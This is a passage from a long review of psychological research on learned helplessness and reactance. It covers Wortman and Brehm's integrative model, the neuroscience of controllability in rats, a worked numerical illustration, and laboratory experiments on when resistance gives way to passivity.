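Some experiments find no effect on performance. In *Experimentally induced learned helplessness*, students who received feedback unrelated to their answers became more anxious, depressed and hostile, but did no worse than others on the next task. In Hejka's experiments, performance worsened under some conditions and improved under others. After a complex first task with loud noise, people were worse at escaping a quiet sound. After a complex first task at either volume, they did better when the second sound was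 loud. After a simple first task, they did worse regardless of how loud the first sounds were. Hejka noted that a disproportionate number of the studies reporting impaired performance had used loud sounds and simple tasks, so the published studies may make helplessness look more general than it is.

### Other reasons for doing badly

Poor performance after a loss of control could have causes other than an expectation that nothing will work, including a physical one. Anisman, DeCatanzaro and Remington argued that after inescapable shock, animals find it harder to keep moving vigorously when shocked again. The animals escaped better when the researchers kept them moving, for example by briefly interrupting the shock. This difficulty could explain much of why animals struggle with demanding escape tasks, but not why students who fail at card puzzles are slower to move a knob.

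Ordinary fatigue is easier to rule out when the comparison group has done the same work. Dogs that could stop the shock received as much of it as the yoked dogs, and students with solvable puzzles worked through as many cards as students with unsolvable ones. Such comparisons are rare outside the laboratory. Someone who has spent a year applying for jobs may be exhausted, and rest might restore their effort without changing their view of their chances.

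People may also hold back to protect their self-esteem, an explanation Hejka lists as "egotism". A student who hardly tries at the anagrams can blame his failure on lack of effort rather than lack of ability. He may believe that effort would help and still avoid it, because trying hard and failing would be humiliating.

An experimenter can test whether students give up to protect their self-esteem or because they believe effort is useless by telling them that the next task is extremely hard. Students protecting their self-esteem now have an excuse for failing, so they can safely try and should do better, while those who believe effort is useless have even less reason to try. The usual experiments only measure performance after failure, so they can't distinguish between the two explanations.

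How people explain their failure seems to matter. *Learned helplessness, depression, and the attribution of failure (1976)* reports an experiment in which depressed students did much better on anagrams when they attributed their earlier failure to the difficulty of the problems rather than their own incompetence. The paper concludes that failure produces these deficits in people only when it lowers their belief in their own competence. This is hard to reconcile with the original theory, since a problem that nobody can solve is the clearest example of an outcome beyond a person's control.

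In 1978 Lyn Abramson, Seligman and John Teasdale revised the theory to include these explanations. They distinguished causes inside the person from those outside, lasting causes from temporary ones, and causes that affect everything from those limited to one situation. An unemployed man who blames his situation on bad management at the local mill has a reason to look for work in the next town, but one who blames it on being useless at everything has no reason to look anywhere. Hejka complained that the revised theory was harder to test, because researchers now had to measure what people perceived and how they explained it.

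Anxiety is another possible cause, since a student who has just failed repeatedly may be too nervous to think. *Learned helplessness, depression, and anxiety* compared how much people's expectations changed after success and failure. On a task of skill, people who were both depressed and anxious changed their expectations less than people who were only anxious, who did not differ from people who were neither. Anxiety alone therefore didn't produce the smaller changes, though it could still impair performance in other ways. The researchers could not study depression on its own because they found almost nobody who was depressed without being anxious.

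Seligman proposed helplessness as a model of depression because the two are so similar. Maier and Seligman report an experiment in which students solved anagrams that followed a pattern. Students who weren't depressed needed an average of 3.7 successes in a row to notice the pattern if they had heard no noise beforehand, and 6.9 if they had heard noise they couldn't stop. Depressed students who had heard no noise needed 7.1, but those who had heard noise they could stop needed only 4.2, which suggests that a short experience of control helped them.

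Similar scores don't show that depression and learned helplessness have the same cause. Depression can come from many things besides lost control, and some of its signs in animals, such as rats' reduced preference for sugar water after shock, do not depend on control. Learned helplessness is also a narrower idea, since a person can be helpless about one thing without being depressed. And a depressed person may believe that action would work but not care about the result.

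### The reversal

In 2016 Maier and Seligman reversed their explanation. They now think that passivity is the unlearned response to prolonged adversity, and that animals instead learn that they have control.

The evidence comes mostly from male rats. Each rat sits in a small box with a wheel in front of it and electrodes on its tail. One rat can end a shock by turning the wheel, and its yoked partner can't. As Baratta and colleagues describe it, the process in the brain runs as follows:

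1. Shocks excite the *dorsal raphe nucleus*, a small group of cells in the brainstem. The signals that excite it are equally strong whether or not the rat has control.
2. Cells in this nucleus release serotonin in other parts of the brain. In the amygdala the serotonin increases fear, and in the dorsal periaqueductal gray, a region of the midbrain, it inhibits escape.
3. If turning the wheel ends the shock, a loop that includes part of the medial prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, detects the connection. The loop registers how much more likely the shock is to end when the rat acts than when it doesn't.
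4. Prefrontal cells then activate inhibitory cells in the raphe nucleus. These quiet the serotonin cells, so the rat does not become passive.

In a rat without control, the last two steps don't happen. The serotonin cells stay highly active and remain oversensitive for several days, because the receptors that normally restrain them stop working properly. Baratta and colleagues use this to explain why passivity after inescapable shock usually lasts only two or three days. The original theory couldn't easily explain this, since an animal that has learned its actions are useless has no obvious reason to forget it so soon. However, Maier and Seligman's 1976 review reported rats that still failed to escape a week after a single session, so the timing does not fit perfectly.

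The strongest evidence comes from experiments that separated having control from the brain's response to it. When researchers switched off the medial prefrontal cortex in rats that could stop the shocks by turning a wheel, the rats learned to turn it as well as ever but later behaved as if they had had no control. When researchers activated the same region in rats that couldn't stop the shocks, those rats later escaped well. Activating the raphe cells with drugs, without any shock, produced the usual effects of inescapable shock.

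The same circuit may explain immunization. Having control over shocks changes the prefrontal pathway so that later shocks activate it even when the rat can't stop them. Rats that had control over shocks when young were still protected as adults, 56 days later. The protection also extended to other kinds of stress. Rats that had controlled shocks coped better with defeat by another rat a week later, even though the defeat took place on a different floor of the building with different experimenters.

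Control does not normally protect female rats. They learn to turn the wheel as well as males do, but end up as fearful and as poor at escaping as females without control. They seem to learn the movement as a habit, using a brain circuit that doesn't track whether the action causes the result. When researchers blocked one type of dopamine receptor in the prefrontal cortex, the females switched to the circuit that does, and control began to protect them. An animal can therefore have control and use it successfully without benefiting from it.

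Much less of this is established for humans. Tafet and Ortiz Alonso (2025), in *Learned helplessness and learned controllability*, associate a sense of control with more activity in parts of the prefrontal cortex and less in the raphe nucleus and the amygdala. But their account combines animal and human research, and an association can't show that the prefrontal activity causes the protection. Baratta and colleagues do not assess the human evidence, and say it is uncertain which part of the human brain corresponds to the crucial region in rats. Perhaps 5% of the output cells in the relevant layer of that region connect to the raphe nucleus, so they would be difficult to target in a person.

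### Why resistance might stop

The two explanations imply different reasons for a person to stop resisting. Suppose two tenants spend the winter without reliable heating. One calls the landlord every day without result, while the other never calls. On the original theory, the tenant who calls should become helpless sooner, because she learns from each failed call that calling is useless. On the revised theory, both should become passive because both are suffering the same cold without control, and the calls matter mainly because one of them might work.

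The students in Hiroto and Seligman's baseline group, who only had to listen to the noise, did better at the later tasks than the students who had tried and failed. This is rough evidence that unpleasantness without control is not enough to make people passive, so the original explanation still seems to fit better for people facing mild noise and puzzles. The noise may have been too mild to set off the stress response that shocks cause in rats. If so, failure could teach people to give up in small matters, while prolonged adversity wears them down in serious ones.

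On either account, people who are used to having control should resist for longer. The dogs that had learned to escape pressed the useless panels more, and rats that had controlled shocks later pushed harder than other rats when competing for a warm place to sit. People who lose a freedom by definition believed they had it, and they may have used it successfully for years. This could be why the man in Marienthal wrote 130 job applications before he stopped.

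The rat circuit gives no reason to expect passivity when life without control is pleasant, because the raphe nucleus activates only under some form of stress. The original theory predicted passivity even then, since pleasant outcomes can also be uncontrollable. Stroebel's monkeys became listless although he had stopped exposing them to heat, noise and shocks, but they had also lost a lever they had learned to rely on.

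## The integrative model and the switch from resistance to passivity

Wortman and Brehm's 1975 account, usually called the *integrative model*, explains both resistance and passivity by a person's expectation of control. People resist while they expect to regain control and become passive once they no longer do. Failed attempts lower this expectation, so the same person can resist at first and later become passive. The *switch* is the point at which resistance gives way to passivity.

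As Hejka summarises it, the argument has five steps:

1. People begin with some expectation of control over an outcome.
2. While that expectation lasts, losing control arouses reactance, and the reactance is stronger the more the outcome matters.
3. Repeated failure lowers the expectation.
4. Once the expectation is gone, people stop trying and become helpless.
5. The more the outcome matters, the more helpless they become.

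There are reasons to doubt every step.

People in the standard experiments do expect control at first, but mostly because the experimenter tells them they have it. Hiroto and Seligman's students, for example, heard that they could do something to stop the tone. Wortman and Brehm pointed out that a student who has struggled with a useless button may not believe the experimenter's next promise, that the anagrams have solutions. If he then does badly, he may have learned only that this experimenter can't be trusted. In the model, the expectation of control can come from a promise, since a promise was enough to create a freedom in the candy bar experiment. But helplessness, unlike distrust of one experimenter, should persist when somebody else sets the next task.

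People also probably don't always try harder for things that matter more. In 1983 Pyszczynski and Greenberg told some people that a test predicted academic and career success, and told others that the scores meant little. They also led people to believe that their chances of doing well were either good or poor. When the test seemed to matter, people with poor chances planned to make less effort than people with good ones, perhaps to protect their self-esteem. When it didn't seem to matter, their chances made no difference to the effort they planned. A defender of the model can reply that this test mattered only because it reflected on people's ability. A tenant without heating has good reason to want it back, and failing to get it doesn't reflect on her ability.

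The claim that failure lowers the expectation of control assumes that people notice when their actions make no difference, and often they don't. In a 1982 experiment by Boyd, students tried to stop a loud noise by naming one of four features. Those whose answers had no effect still settled on a favourite, and gave it just over two-thirds of the time. Barber and Winefield found in 1986 that students who had worked on insoluble problems still rated themselves as having some control. Eisenberger and Leonard found in 1980 that failure can even make people more persistent, although the extra persistence tended to fade when failure continued and the feedback indicated that success was impossible. The model is consistent with these findings if the expectation of control depends on the number of failures a person can't explain away, rather than the number of times their actions made no difference.

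Wortman and Brehm suggested that some students who do badly after uncontrollable outcomes have not given up. They may be annoyed with the experimenter and reassert control by refusing to cooperate. This is plausible, since many experiments have reported hostility in such students. But if reactance can produce both good and bad scores, no score can count against their model's prediction that reactance comes first. Researchers would also need to observe behavior, such as whether a student sits passively or argues.

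The last step doesn't follow from the others. Two people who have both stopped trying are making the same effort, however much they once cared. "More helpless" could still mean that one of them is sadder, takes longer to start again, or gives up on more things. That would make sense if losing something important is more distressing, but the model would then have to include distress as well as expectation.

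### What the model predicts

The model's predictions for how people will do on a later, solvable task depend on how often they have failed and how much the outcome matters:

| | Outcome matters little | Outcome matters a lot |
|---|---|---|
| **Few failures** | No change, or slightly better than people who had no failures | Much better |
| **Many failures** | Worse | Worse still |

Neither of the older theories predicts this whole pattern. In the integrative model, caring more about the outcome helps people at first and harms them later. Experiments that varied both the number of failures and their importance have often, but not always, supported this.

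The table has no numbers because the model doesn't specify how many failures are "few". If one failure improves performance and four impair it, the switch came somewhere in between. If one failure already impairs it, a defender can say the switch came sooner than expected. If six failures have no effect, a defender can say improvement and decline cancelled each other out. A researcher can rule out such after-the-fact explanations only by measuring how much control people expect as the failures accumulate, and checking that performance starts to decline when they stop expecting any.

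The integrative model predicts that people who expect no control from the start will become passive without resisting first, because they have no freedom to defend. Hejka cites experiments that fit this prediction, in which people with low expectations of success did worse on a later task than people with high expectations. The result also depended on how strongly they wanted to achieve.

Experiments on instructions give mixed support for the prediction. Harris and Tryon found in 1983 that uncontrollable outcomes impaired later performance in people who had believed the insoluble task could be solved, but not in those who knew it couldn't. But when Barber and Winefield told one group of students that they were playing a guessing game with no solution, these students later did as badly as students who had expected to succeed.

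The two findings conflict. The model's prediction of immediate passivity makes most sense for people who expect no control over the later task as well as the puzzle. Expecting no control over the puzzle alone may not be enough, since a person can know that a lottery is random and still expect to pass an exam.

### Effort, difficulty and the point of giving up

In his later work on motivation, Brehm returned to the question of when people stop resisting. *The Intensity of Motivation* (Brehm & Self, 1989) distinguishes the effort a person would be willing to make from the effort they actually make at a given moment. The first, called *potential motivation*, depends on how strongly the person needs the outcome, how valuable it is, and how likely the right action, properly carried out, is to bring it about.

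Potential motivation sets only an upper limit on effort. Below that limit, Brehm and Self argue, effort depends on how difficult the task is, because people and animals conserve energy by doing no more than they need to. Effort therefore rises with difficulty until the task becomes impossible or no longer worth the trouble, and then falls to little or nothing. A person who has just had dinner will do little to get a hamburger, while one who hasn't eaten all day may do a lot. But nobody gathers their strength to jump 20 feet into the air, however useful it would be, because it is impossible.

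In Brehm and Self's version of the theory, a tenant who can get her heating back with one phone call will put in only that much effort, whether she is chilly or freezing. How much she needs the heating matters only when getting it back becomes hard, because it determines how far she will go. Schumpe and Leander instead describe the theory as multiplying importance by difficulty.

Many tests of this theory measure the heart and circulation because researchers assume that the body prepares for expected effort. In a 1986 experiment by Wright and colleagues, people could win a pen by memorising three-letter nonsense strings within two minutes. They had to learn 2, 6 or 20 strings, and the experimenters described 20 as impossible for most people. Just before the start, systolic blood pressure (the higher number in a reading) had risen most in the people who had to learn 6, but heart rate showed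 no such difference.

Obrist and colleagues had found a similar pattern in 1978 when people could avoid electric shocks by reacting quickly to a tone. One group had an easy time limit, which they met on 671 of 680 trials, and another had a nearly impossible one, which they met on 30 of 646. A third group had to react as fast as they could and then keep getting faster. Heart rate and systolic blood pressure rose most in this third group. When Light and Obrist later paid people 20 cents for each success instead of threatening them with shocks, the easy and difficult versions produced similar readings. About half of those with the easy limit said they had tried their hardest throughout, so they may not have realised how little effort they needed.

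People who lose control of something usually have to find out how hard it will be to regain it. In Elliott's 1969 experiment, people earned money by telling tones apart, and learned how hard this was only by doing it. Their heart rates fell over time when the tones were very distinct or almost identical, and rose when the difference was moderate. But each person faced only one level of difficulty, and none had lost a freedom. The experiment supports the general shape of the theory but doesn't show anyone trying harder and then giving up.

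Knowing what to do can also be hard, apart from the effort of doing it. Wright tested this in 1984 by offering people a way to avoid shocks that required a hard squeeze on one of two hand grips. Some could easily tell which grip to use, while others had to work it out from a confusing test. The confused group showed less arousal. Wright suggested that the two difficulties together may have made them give up, though he had not predicted this. If he was right, people who have lost control and don't know what might restore it could give up sooner than we would expect from the physical effort alone.

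The theory offers a reason why effort might rise before it stops when people lose control. After a failed attempt, a person may conclude that the task is harder than they thought, which calls for more effort, and that even a good attempt may not work, which lowers the effort they are willing to make. The tenant whose calls go unanswered writes a formal letter, and when that fails she considers going to court. Each step takes more work than the last, while she grows less confident that any step will help. She stops when the next step would take more effort than she is willing to make.

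Wright, Agatarap and Mlynski applied this theory to reactance in 2015. As *New Directions in Reactance Research* summarises their proposal, reactance makes people more willing to work for a lost freedom, but what they do depends on what can, will and must be done to restore it. A person could therefore feel strong reactance but make little effort because little is needed, or none because no effort would succeed. The theory also implies that people stop trying suddenly, whereas Maier and Seligman's typical helpless student gave up on each anagram a little sooner than on the one before. Perhaps he decided about each anagram separately, and the most effort he was willing to make kept falling.

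### A worked example

The following example makes the switch more precise. The rule and its numbers are only an illustration, and do not come from Wortman and Brehm or from Brehm and Self. Suppose a person judges their chances from their own record. Before the loss, they had succeeded *a* times and failed *b* times at this sort of thing. After *n* further failures, their expectation of control is

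a / (a + b + n)

They keep trying as long as the importance of the outcome multiplied by this expectation is at least the cost of one more attempt. Say the importance is 10 and the cost is 3. Someone with 8 successes and 2 failures behind them starts with an expectation of 0.8. After 16 more failures it has fallen to 8/26, and 10 × 8/26 is about 3.08, so they try again. After the 17th it is 8/27, which gives 2.96, and they stop. The table compares people with different records, and shows what happens when the importance doubles:

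| Earlier record | Starting expectation | Gives up at (importance 10) | Gives up at (importance 20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 successes, 2 failures | 0.8 | 17th failure | 44th failure |
| 4 successes, 1 failure | 0.8 | 9th failure | 22nd failure |
| 2 successes, 2 failures | 0.5 | 3rd failure | 10th failure |

The first two people start equally confident, but the one with the longer record keeps trying almost twice as long, because each new failure is a smaller part of that person's experience. This resembles immunization, the protection that earlier success gave Seligman and Maier's dogs. A person with no past successes has an expectation of zero and never tries, which matches the integrative model's prediction for people who expect no control from the start.

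The rule explains when effort stops, but not why it should first increase. Each failure lowers the expectation and with it the value of trying, so if effort followed that value, it would decline from the first failure. Explaining the increase requires adding either reactance itself or Brehm and Self's idea that people work harder as the task becomes more difficult.

The rule also doesn't explain why importance would deepen helplessness. After 20 failures, the person with 8 earlier successes has given up if the importance is 10, but is still trying if it is 20. After 44 failures, they have given up in either case. Wortman and Brehm, however, predict that after many failures the person who cares more will do worse. This could be true if importance adds to the distress of failing, or if people protect their self-esteem most carefully when a test seems to matter, but a simple comparison of costs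 and benefits doesn't predict it.

The importance of an outcome may also change. In a 1982 experiment by Pyszczynski, people entered a lottery for a pizza voucher and rated the prize as less attractive when their chance of winning was low. If people play down an outcome as it becomes less likely, they will stop resisting sooner than the table indicates. Someone who learns that a loss is final may stop without failing first. *Reactance Versus Rationalization* reports that people who expected a restriction to be certain viewed it more favourably and valued the lost freedom less.

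Once people stop trying, nothing happens to raise their expectation of control, even if control returns. A tenant who no longer calls won't discover that the building has a new owner who answers the phone. McReynolds made a similar argument about the laboratory experiments in 1980. People who have stopped responding may do badly on the next task because they never find out that the rules have changed. Maier replied that almost any experiment with two phases and some rewards or punishments involves a change of rules, so the argument explained little. Still, McReynolds's argument gives a possible reason why a demonstration might help. Hirt and Genshaft found in 1981 that just watching someone solve the problems that had seemed insoluble reduced the later deficit.

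### How a loss of control spreads to new settings

The worked example covers only one kind of outcome. The man in Marienthal stopped writing applications, but he also hardly left the house. A theory of the switch should explain why giving up in one setting might lead to giving up in others. Rigoli, Pezzulo and Dolan (2016), in *Prospective and Pavlovian mechanisms in aversive behaviour*, built a computer model of how this could happen.

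In the model, two systems compete to control a simulated rat. A planning system compares the likely results of pulling a chain, pressing a lever and doing nothing, and then selects one. The other system triggers an innate reaction to danger, in this case freezing. The more control the rat perceives, the more the planning system determines what the rat does.

The model has two estimates of control. One applies only to the current setting and equals the difference in value between the best and worst actions, so it is zero if every action leads to the same result. The other is general, and after each trial it moves part of the way towards the estimate for whichever setting the rat is in.

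Rigoli and colleagues first put two identical simulated rats in a setting where a shock came 90% of the time whatever they did. One had 500 trials and the other had 7,000. Both then moved to a new setting, where pulling the chain avoided the shock 90% of the time and anything else avoided it only 10%. The program cleared everything the rats had learned except their general estimate of control. After 500 trials, this estimate was still high enough for the first rat to plan its actions in the new setting. After 7,000 trials, it had fallen too far for the second rat to do the same, and that rat froze in the new setting too.

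The simulation shows that a general estimate of control is enough to spread helplessness, but it does not show that people have such an estimate. Rigoli and colleagues included it to reproduce learned helplessness. The number of simulated trials has no direct meaning for real animals, since Seligman and Maier's dogs received only 64 shocks in the hammock. The simulated rats also show no reactance. In the uncontrollable setting, planning loses influence as trials go on, without any initial increase in effort.

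The model does suggest why importance might deepen passivity. The more severe the punishment the rat expects, the stronger its tendency to freeze. Rigoli and colleagues connect this with an experiment in which pressing a bar to avoid a shock became less likely as the shock became stronger. People facing something terrible might likewise become passive out of fear, even if they could do something about it. But this fear should interfere from the beginning, whereas Wortman and Brehm expect importance to increase effort until people stop expecting to have control.

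### When a second threat arouses more reactance

The integrative model suggests that reactance should weaken as losses accumulate, but Jason Siegel and Benjamin Rosenberg propose that it can strengthen instead. In what they call the *reactive spiral*, a person already experiencing reactance becomes more sensitive to the next threat. *Don't Tread on Me* proposes that anger and negative thoughts left over from one threat affect how the person interprets another. The first threat has to be strong enough to arouse reactance, and the second has to arrive before that reactance fades.

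*The reactive spiral* (2024) describes a test of this idea with 130 participants. Some did a writing task designed to arouse reactance, and the rest did a harmless one. Everyone then read a message that threatened either a large or a small restriction of their choices. Among people who faced the large restriction, those who had done the reactance task saw a greater threat, felt angrier and judged the policy more harshly. The two threats did not have to concern the same thing for this effect to occur, contrary to Brehm's earlier expectation.

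The participants also said whether they intended to contact the university president about the restriction. The two groups that faced the large restriction showed no statistically significant difference in this intention. A further analysis found an indirect link, in which the writing task increased anger and perceived threat, and these were associated with a stronger intention to act. The experiment therefore gives stronger evidence that a second threat increases anger than that it increases resistance. None of the participants had tried and failed to regain a freedom during the experiment, so it gave them no reason to expect less control.

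A first threat can also reduce reactance to a second one without making anyone helpless. Schumpe and colleagues showed in 2020 that a persuasive message arouses less reactance if people have first read another message that annoys them. In this *reactance decoy* effect, people vent their reactance on the first message and have less need to assert themselves against the next.

A second threat may thus arouse more or less reactance depending on what happens after the first. If people are still angry and have had no chance to respond, the spiral should apply. If they have already vented their anger on something else, the decoy effect should apply, and if they have fought back repeatedly and lost, helplessness should follow. For example, a tenant might be furious if her landlord announces three new rules in a week, but she might eventually become passive if the landlord hears and rejects her appeal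 against each rule.

This is only a guess about longer conflicts, because the experiments on spirals and decoys are short and use messages. The accounts are also compatible. A tenant could grow angrier with each new rule while losing hope of changing any of them, and her anger might rise after she stopped appealing.

### Other proposed sequences

Several other psychologists have described struggle followed by passivity. Eric Klinger, also writing in 1975, proposed that when people have to give up a goal they are committed to, they first try harder, then become aggressive, then depressed, and finally recover as they let the goal go. John Bowlby described young children separated from their mothers as passing through protest, despair and detachment. A child in the detachment stage may seem to have settled down, but show little interest in the mother when she returns.

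Both sequences begin much as Wortman and Brehm's does, but neither is quite about control. The children Bowlby described had lost a person they were attached to, and might have despaired even if they had kept every other freedom. The people Klinger described could become depressed after losing something they had never controlled. Klinger's account also continues past the switch, until the person no longer wants the goal, whereas the integrative model ends with helplessness.

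Barber suggested in 1989 that there may be more than one switch. In his account, failure has no effect at first. People then become helpless when they run out of simple solutions, recover as they think of more complicated ones, and become helpless again when those run out. If so, someone who seems to have given up may just not have thought of the next solution yet, and a single test of their performance could fall in either a period of helplessness or a period of recovery.

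### When giving up is sensible

Wortman and Brehm objected to always treating passivity as a defect. Helplessness experiments always end with a task that people can master, so those who have stopped trying look foolish. In real life, many outcomes are beyond a person's control, and giving up may then be the best response. Continuing to fight may be more stressful than accepting defeat.

Wortman and Brehm had the same doubt about immunization, the training Seligman had recommended to help people resist helplessness by showing them that they can control what happens to them. They warned that it could be dangerous for someone who later faces an uncontrollable situation, since it would teach them to persist for longer with no chance of success. They thought the best therapy might include experience of both controllable and uncontrollable outcomes, with instruction in how to tell them apart.

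In the worked example, the person with 8 earlier successes makes 17 failed attempts before giving up, at a total cost of 51. The person with 2 successes and 2 failures makes 3, at a total cost of 9. If nothing could have worked, the more confident person has wasted 42 more. But if each attempt had a 40% chance of success, enough to make trying worthwhile, the less confident person would still fail three times in a row and give up about 22% of the time. The more confident person would almost never give up before succeeding.

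Neither person can avoid both risks, because a run of failures looks the same whether success is impossible or just slow to come. Wortman and Dintzer argued in 1978 that believing one has no control is harmful only when the belief is false, and that recognising a real lack of control saves people time and effort.

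## Laboratory tests of the sequence

Researchers have tested the integrative model mainly by varying how often people fail before everyone attempts the same solvable task. If the model is right, people who failed once or twice should do better at this task than people who did not fail, and people who failed many times should do worse. Most of the experiments date from the 1970s and 1980s, and most used students and unsolvable puzzles with invented feedback.

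### The students who stood up

Some of the earliest evidence of resistance came from researchers who were looking for helplessness. Roth and Bootzin (1974), in *Effects of experimentally induced expectancies of external control*, divided 28 undergraduates into four groups. The first group worked on one unsolvable puzzle and the second worked on two. Both groups heard "correct" or "incorrect" at random. The third group worked on solvable puzzles, and the fourth had no puzzles.

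All the students then worked on a new puzzle. On some trials a blurred image appeared on the screen, and a student could either put up with it or get up and go to the experimenter. Roth and Bootzin counted how often the students got up and timed how long they took to do so.

Students who had failed stood up more often and sooner than the others, and those who had failed two puzzles did so more than those who had failed one. They also felt more in control of the new puzzle. Roth and Bootzin had expected the opposite. They later suggested that people assert themselves after losing a little control and become passive only if the loss continues.

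Getting up to do something about a blurred picture is an attempt to control something, so it is a more direct sign of resistance than a test score. The students who had failed looked resistant on this measure, but on average they did slightly worse than the rest on the new puzzle. If anything, that makes them look a little helpless, though the differences in performance between the groups were not statistically significant.

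The students may also have stood up sooner to report the blurred picture simply because hearing "incorrect" after answers that seemed right made them suspect faulty equipment. Nobody faced more than two unsolvable puzzles, so the experiment could not show whether the students would eventually have stopped getting up.

### One failure and several

Roth and Kubal tested the curved relationship in *Effects of noncontingent reinforcement on tasks of differing importance* (1975). They gave 63 undergraduates different amounts of failure, including one or three unsolvable puzzles. Performance on a later task improved in some cases and declined in others, and decline was more likely after more failure. Tennen and Eller repeated the experiment in 1977 with similar results, though the improvement after one puzzle was marginal.

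Tennen and Eller measured that improvement against students who had solved their puzzles, so failure may have made the first group try harder, or success may have made the second complacent. Pittman and Pittman avoided this ambiguity in two experiments, published in 1979 and 1980, by including students who had done no puzzles. Students who had failed a few puzzles did better than this group, and students who had failed more did worse.

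Mikulincer, Kedem and Zilkha-Segal (1989), in *Learned helplessness, reactance, and cue utilization*, found the same pattern and also studied how failure affects the use of information. Their participants received no feedback, failed once or failed four times, and then did a memory and visual search task. Some received cues that were relevant to the task, some received irrelevant cues, and some received none. The cues affected performance as follows:

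| Earlier failures | Relevant cues | Irrelevant cues |
|---|---|---|
| None | Better | Worse |
| One | Better | No change |
| Four | No change | No change |

After one failure, people apparently concentrated well enough to use the helpful cues and ignore the others. After four failures, even the helpful cues made no difference. Mikulincer and colleagues attributed the decline to *cognitive interference*, in which thoughts unrelated to the task disrupt performance. Someone in that state may still believe that effort works and still be trying.

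*The conceptualization of helplessness* (1986) gives better evidence that people give up, because it reports what they felt. Students who had faced one unsolvable problem described anger and coping, while those who had faced four described surrender. In another of its experiments, students who felt more helpless did worse on the next task.

These feelings fit the model more closely than test scores do, but Silver and colleagues warn that the experimental situation may keep participants from admitting what they think and feel. A student might not want to tell an experimenter that he is angry with her, or that he stopped trying halfway through.

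### People who blame themselves

What people blame for a failure may affect both their resistance and their later passivity. Someone who blames himself for a first failure has a reason to try harder, since he thinks he could have done better. If he keeps failing and blaming himself, he may conclude that he lacks the ability. Someone who blames circumstances has less reason to try harder at first, but less reason to doubt himself later.

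Mikulincer found such a pattern in *Reactance and helplessness following exposure to unsolvable problems*. He classified undergraduates by whether they usually blamed themselves or circumstances for bad events. After one unsolvable problem, those who blamed themselves were more frustrated and hostile than the others, and they did better on the next task. After four unsolvable problems, they felt more incompetent than the others and did worse.

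Mikulincer measured these habits of explanation but did not assign them, so the two kinds of student may have differed in other ways. Perhaps people who blame themselves also care more about doing well, which could make them angrier after one failure and more upset after four.

In a 1979 experiment, Dyck, Vallentyne and Breen had already avoided this problem. They led people who did poorly at finding hidden figures to blame either their own incompetence or the difficulty of the task. After 12 problems, people who blamed their incompetence persisted longer at tracing figures than people who blamed the task, but after 25 problems they persisted less. Because the experimenters supplied the explanations, the reversal is good evidence that blame itself has an effect, at least on persistence.

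Tennen and Eller changed the explanation for failure differently, by telling one group that its three unsolvable puzzles were getting harder. These students did slightly better than the comparison groups, though the difference was not statistically significant. Students who had three puzzles without this explanation did worse. Both groups had failed equally often, so the number of failures cannot explain the difference between them. The integrative model can explain it if the explanation stopped students from expecting to fail at the next task.

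In *Attribution Therapy*, Altmaier, Leary and colleagues (1979) studied people who had just received harsh criticism from a peer. The researchers then gave them information that blamed something external. How much the information helped depended on when people received it and on whether they generally thought that they, or outside forces, controlled what happened to them.

Researchers also disagree about how well blame predicts later performance. *Predicting when uncontrollability will produce performance deficits* argues that existing data do not fit the revised helplessness theory's 1978 predictions about when people will perform badly.

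### Tasks that matter

The integrative model predicts that people who care more about an outcome will do better after a few failures and worse after many. Roth and Kubal varied importance by telling some students that their performance was linked to intelligence. Two accounts in the literature conflict on how this affected performance after a single unsolvable puzzle. In one, importance reduced the improvement, which would contradict the model. In the other, the puzzle harmed later performance only when it seemed unimportant, which would partly support the model.

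The abstract of *Effects of noncontingent reinforcement on tasks of differing importance* states that greater importance and more failure both made helplessness more likely. This agrees with the model's prediction for many failures but leaves its prediction for few failures in doubt. However, Hanusa and Schulz found in 1977 that telling people a task was important improved their later performance.

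Mikulincer objected that linking a puzzle to intelligence both makes the puzzle more important and encourages people to blame themselves for failing. In another 1989 experiment, he therefore told some people that the experiment was an important scientific project whose results would lead to recommendations for changing the educational system. He told the others that it was unimportant and that their performance would not determine anything. Each person did four puzzles, either solvable or unsolvable, and then ten problems from a standard reasoning test.

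Before the reasoning test, Mikulincer asked people how well they expected to do and how motivated they were. People who had been given unsolvable puzzles expected less success, whether or not they thought the experiment was important. But only those who thought it was important solved fewer problems than people who had succeeded at the puzzles, and they did worst of all four groups. Among people who thought the experiment was unimportant, those who had failed at the puzzles solved slightly more problems than those who had succeeded, though this difference could easily be due to chance.

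This result is hard to explain with any theory in which low expectations worsen performance by reducing motivation. Under such a theory, someone who cares more should keep trying longer at the same chance of success, as in the earlier worked example.

Mikulincer's own measurements support this. People who thought the experiment was important reported more motivation than people who did not, yet those of them who had failed did worst. Something other than giving up, such as worry about another failure, probably affected them.

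In other experiments, failure also harmed performance only when people thought the task was important. Barber and Winefield found this in 1986, even though they gave students enough unsolvable puzzles that the model would predict some decline in everyone. In *A case study of three theories of learned helplessness* (1988), failure harmed performance only when the later test seemed important, and discouraging people from dwelling on their state reversed the harm. That study varied the importance of the later test, whereas Wortman and Brehm's prediction concerns the importance of what people have lost.

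### Experiments that did not find the sequence

A 1989 experiment by Barber provides some of the clearest evidence against a simple rise and fall. People tried to stop a quiet tone by pressing a button, then faced a new task with two buttons. Barber varied the length of the first task from 5 to 30 trials across six conditions for people without control. On the new task, they did worse than people with control after 10 and 30 trials, but not after the lengths in between. In the other four conditions, they did about as well as people who had skipped the first task, so there was no sign of early improvement.

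Barber proposed more than one switch because of these two dips, but chance could produce a similar pattern. If losing control did the same moderate harm at every length, and each comparison had a one in three chance of detecting it, an experiment with six comparisons would find harm in two of them on average. But this would not explain why the predicted improvement did not appear. A defender of the model could reply that people don't much mind a quiet tone, so losing control over it should arouse little reactance.

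Raps, Peterson and colleagues found in 1982 that performance declined after 45 uncontrollable trials but not after 10, which conflicts with Barber's first dip. The number of puzzles doesn't reliably predict decline either. Bihm, McWhirter and Kidda found no decline after six unsolvable puzzles, although other researchers had found one after three or four.

In some experiments, performance simply worsened as failure increased. Fosco and Geer reported in 1971 that the more unsolvable problems people faced, the more errors they later made on a task where they had to escape shocks. In 1984, Trice gave people one, two or three kinds of unsolvable problem, keeping the total number of trials the same. People did worse the more kinds they had faced. This makes sense if they were judging what to expect from the next task, since failing at word puzzles, analogies and number sequences gives someone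 more reason to expect failure at something new than failing at word puzzles alone.

The dissertation *Personal control in organizations* describes an attempt to extend the model to work settings. The experiment essentially repeated earlier ones that had produced reactance and helplessness, but the task that followed the failures measured how people set goals and sought feedback as well as how they performed. The different amounts of failure did not have the predicted effects. The dissertation attributes this to the weakness of the failure experience and the unfamiliar setting of the later task.

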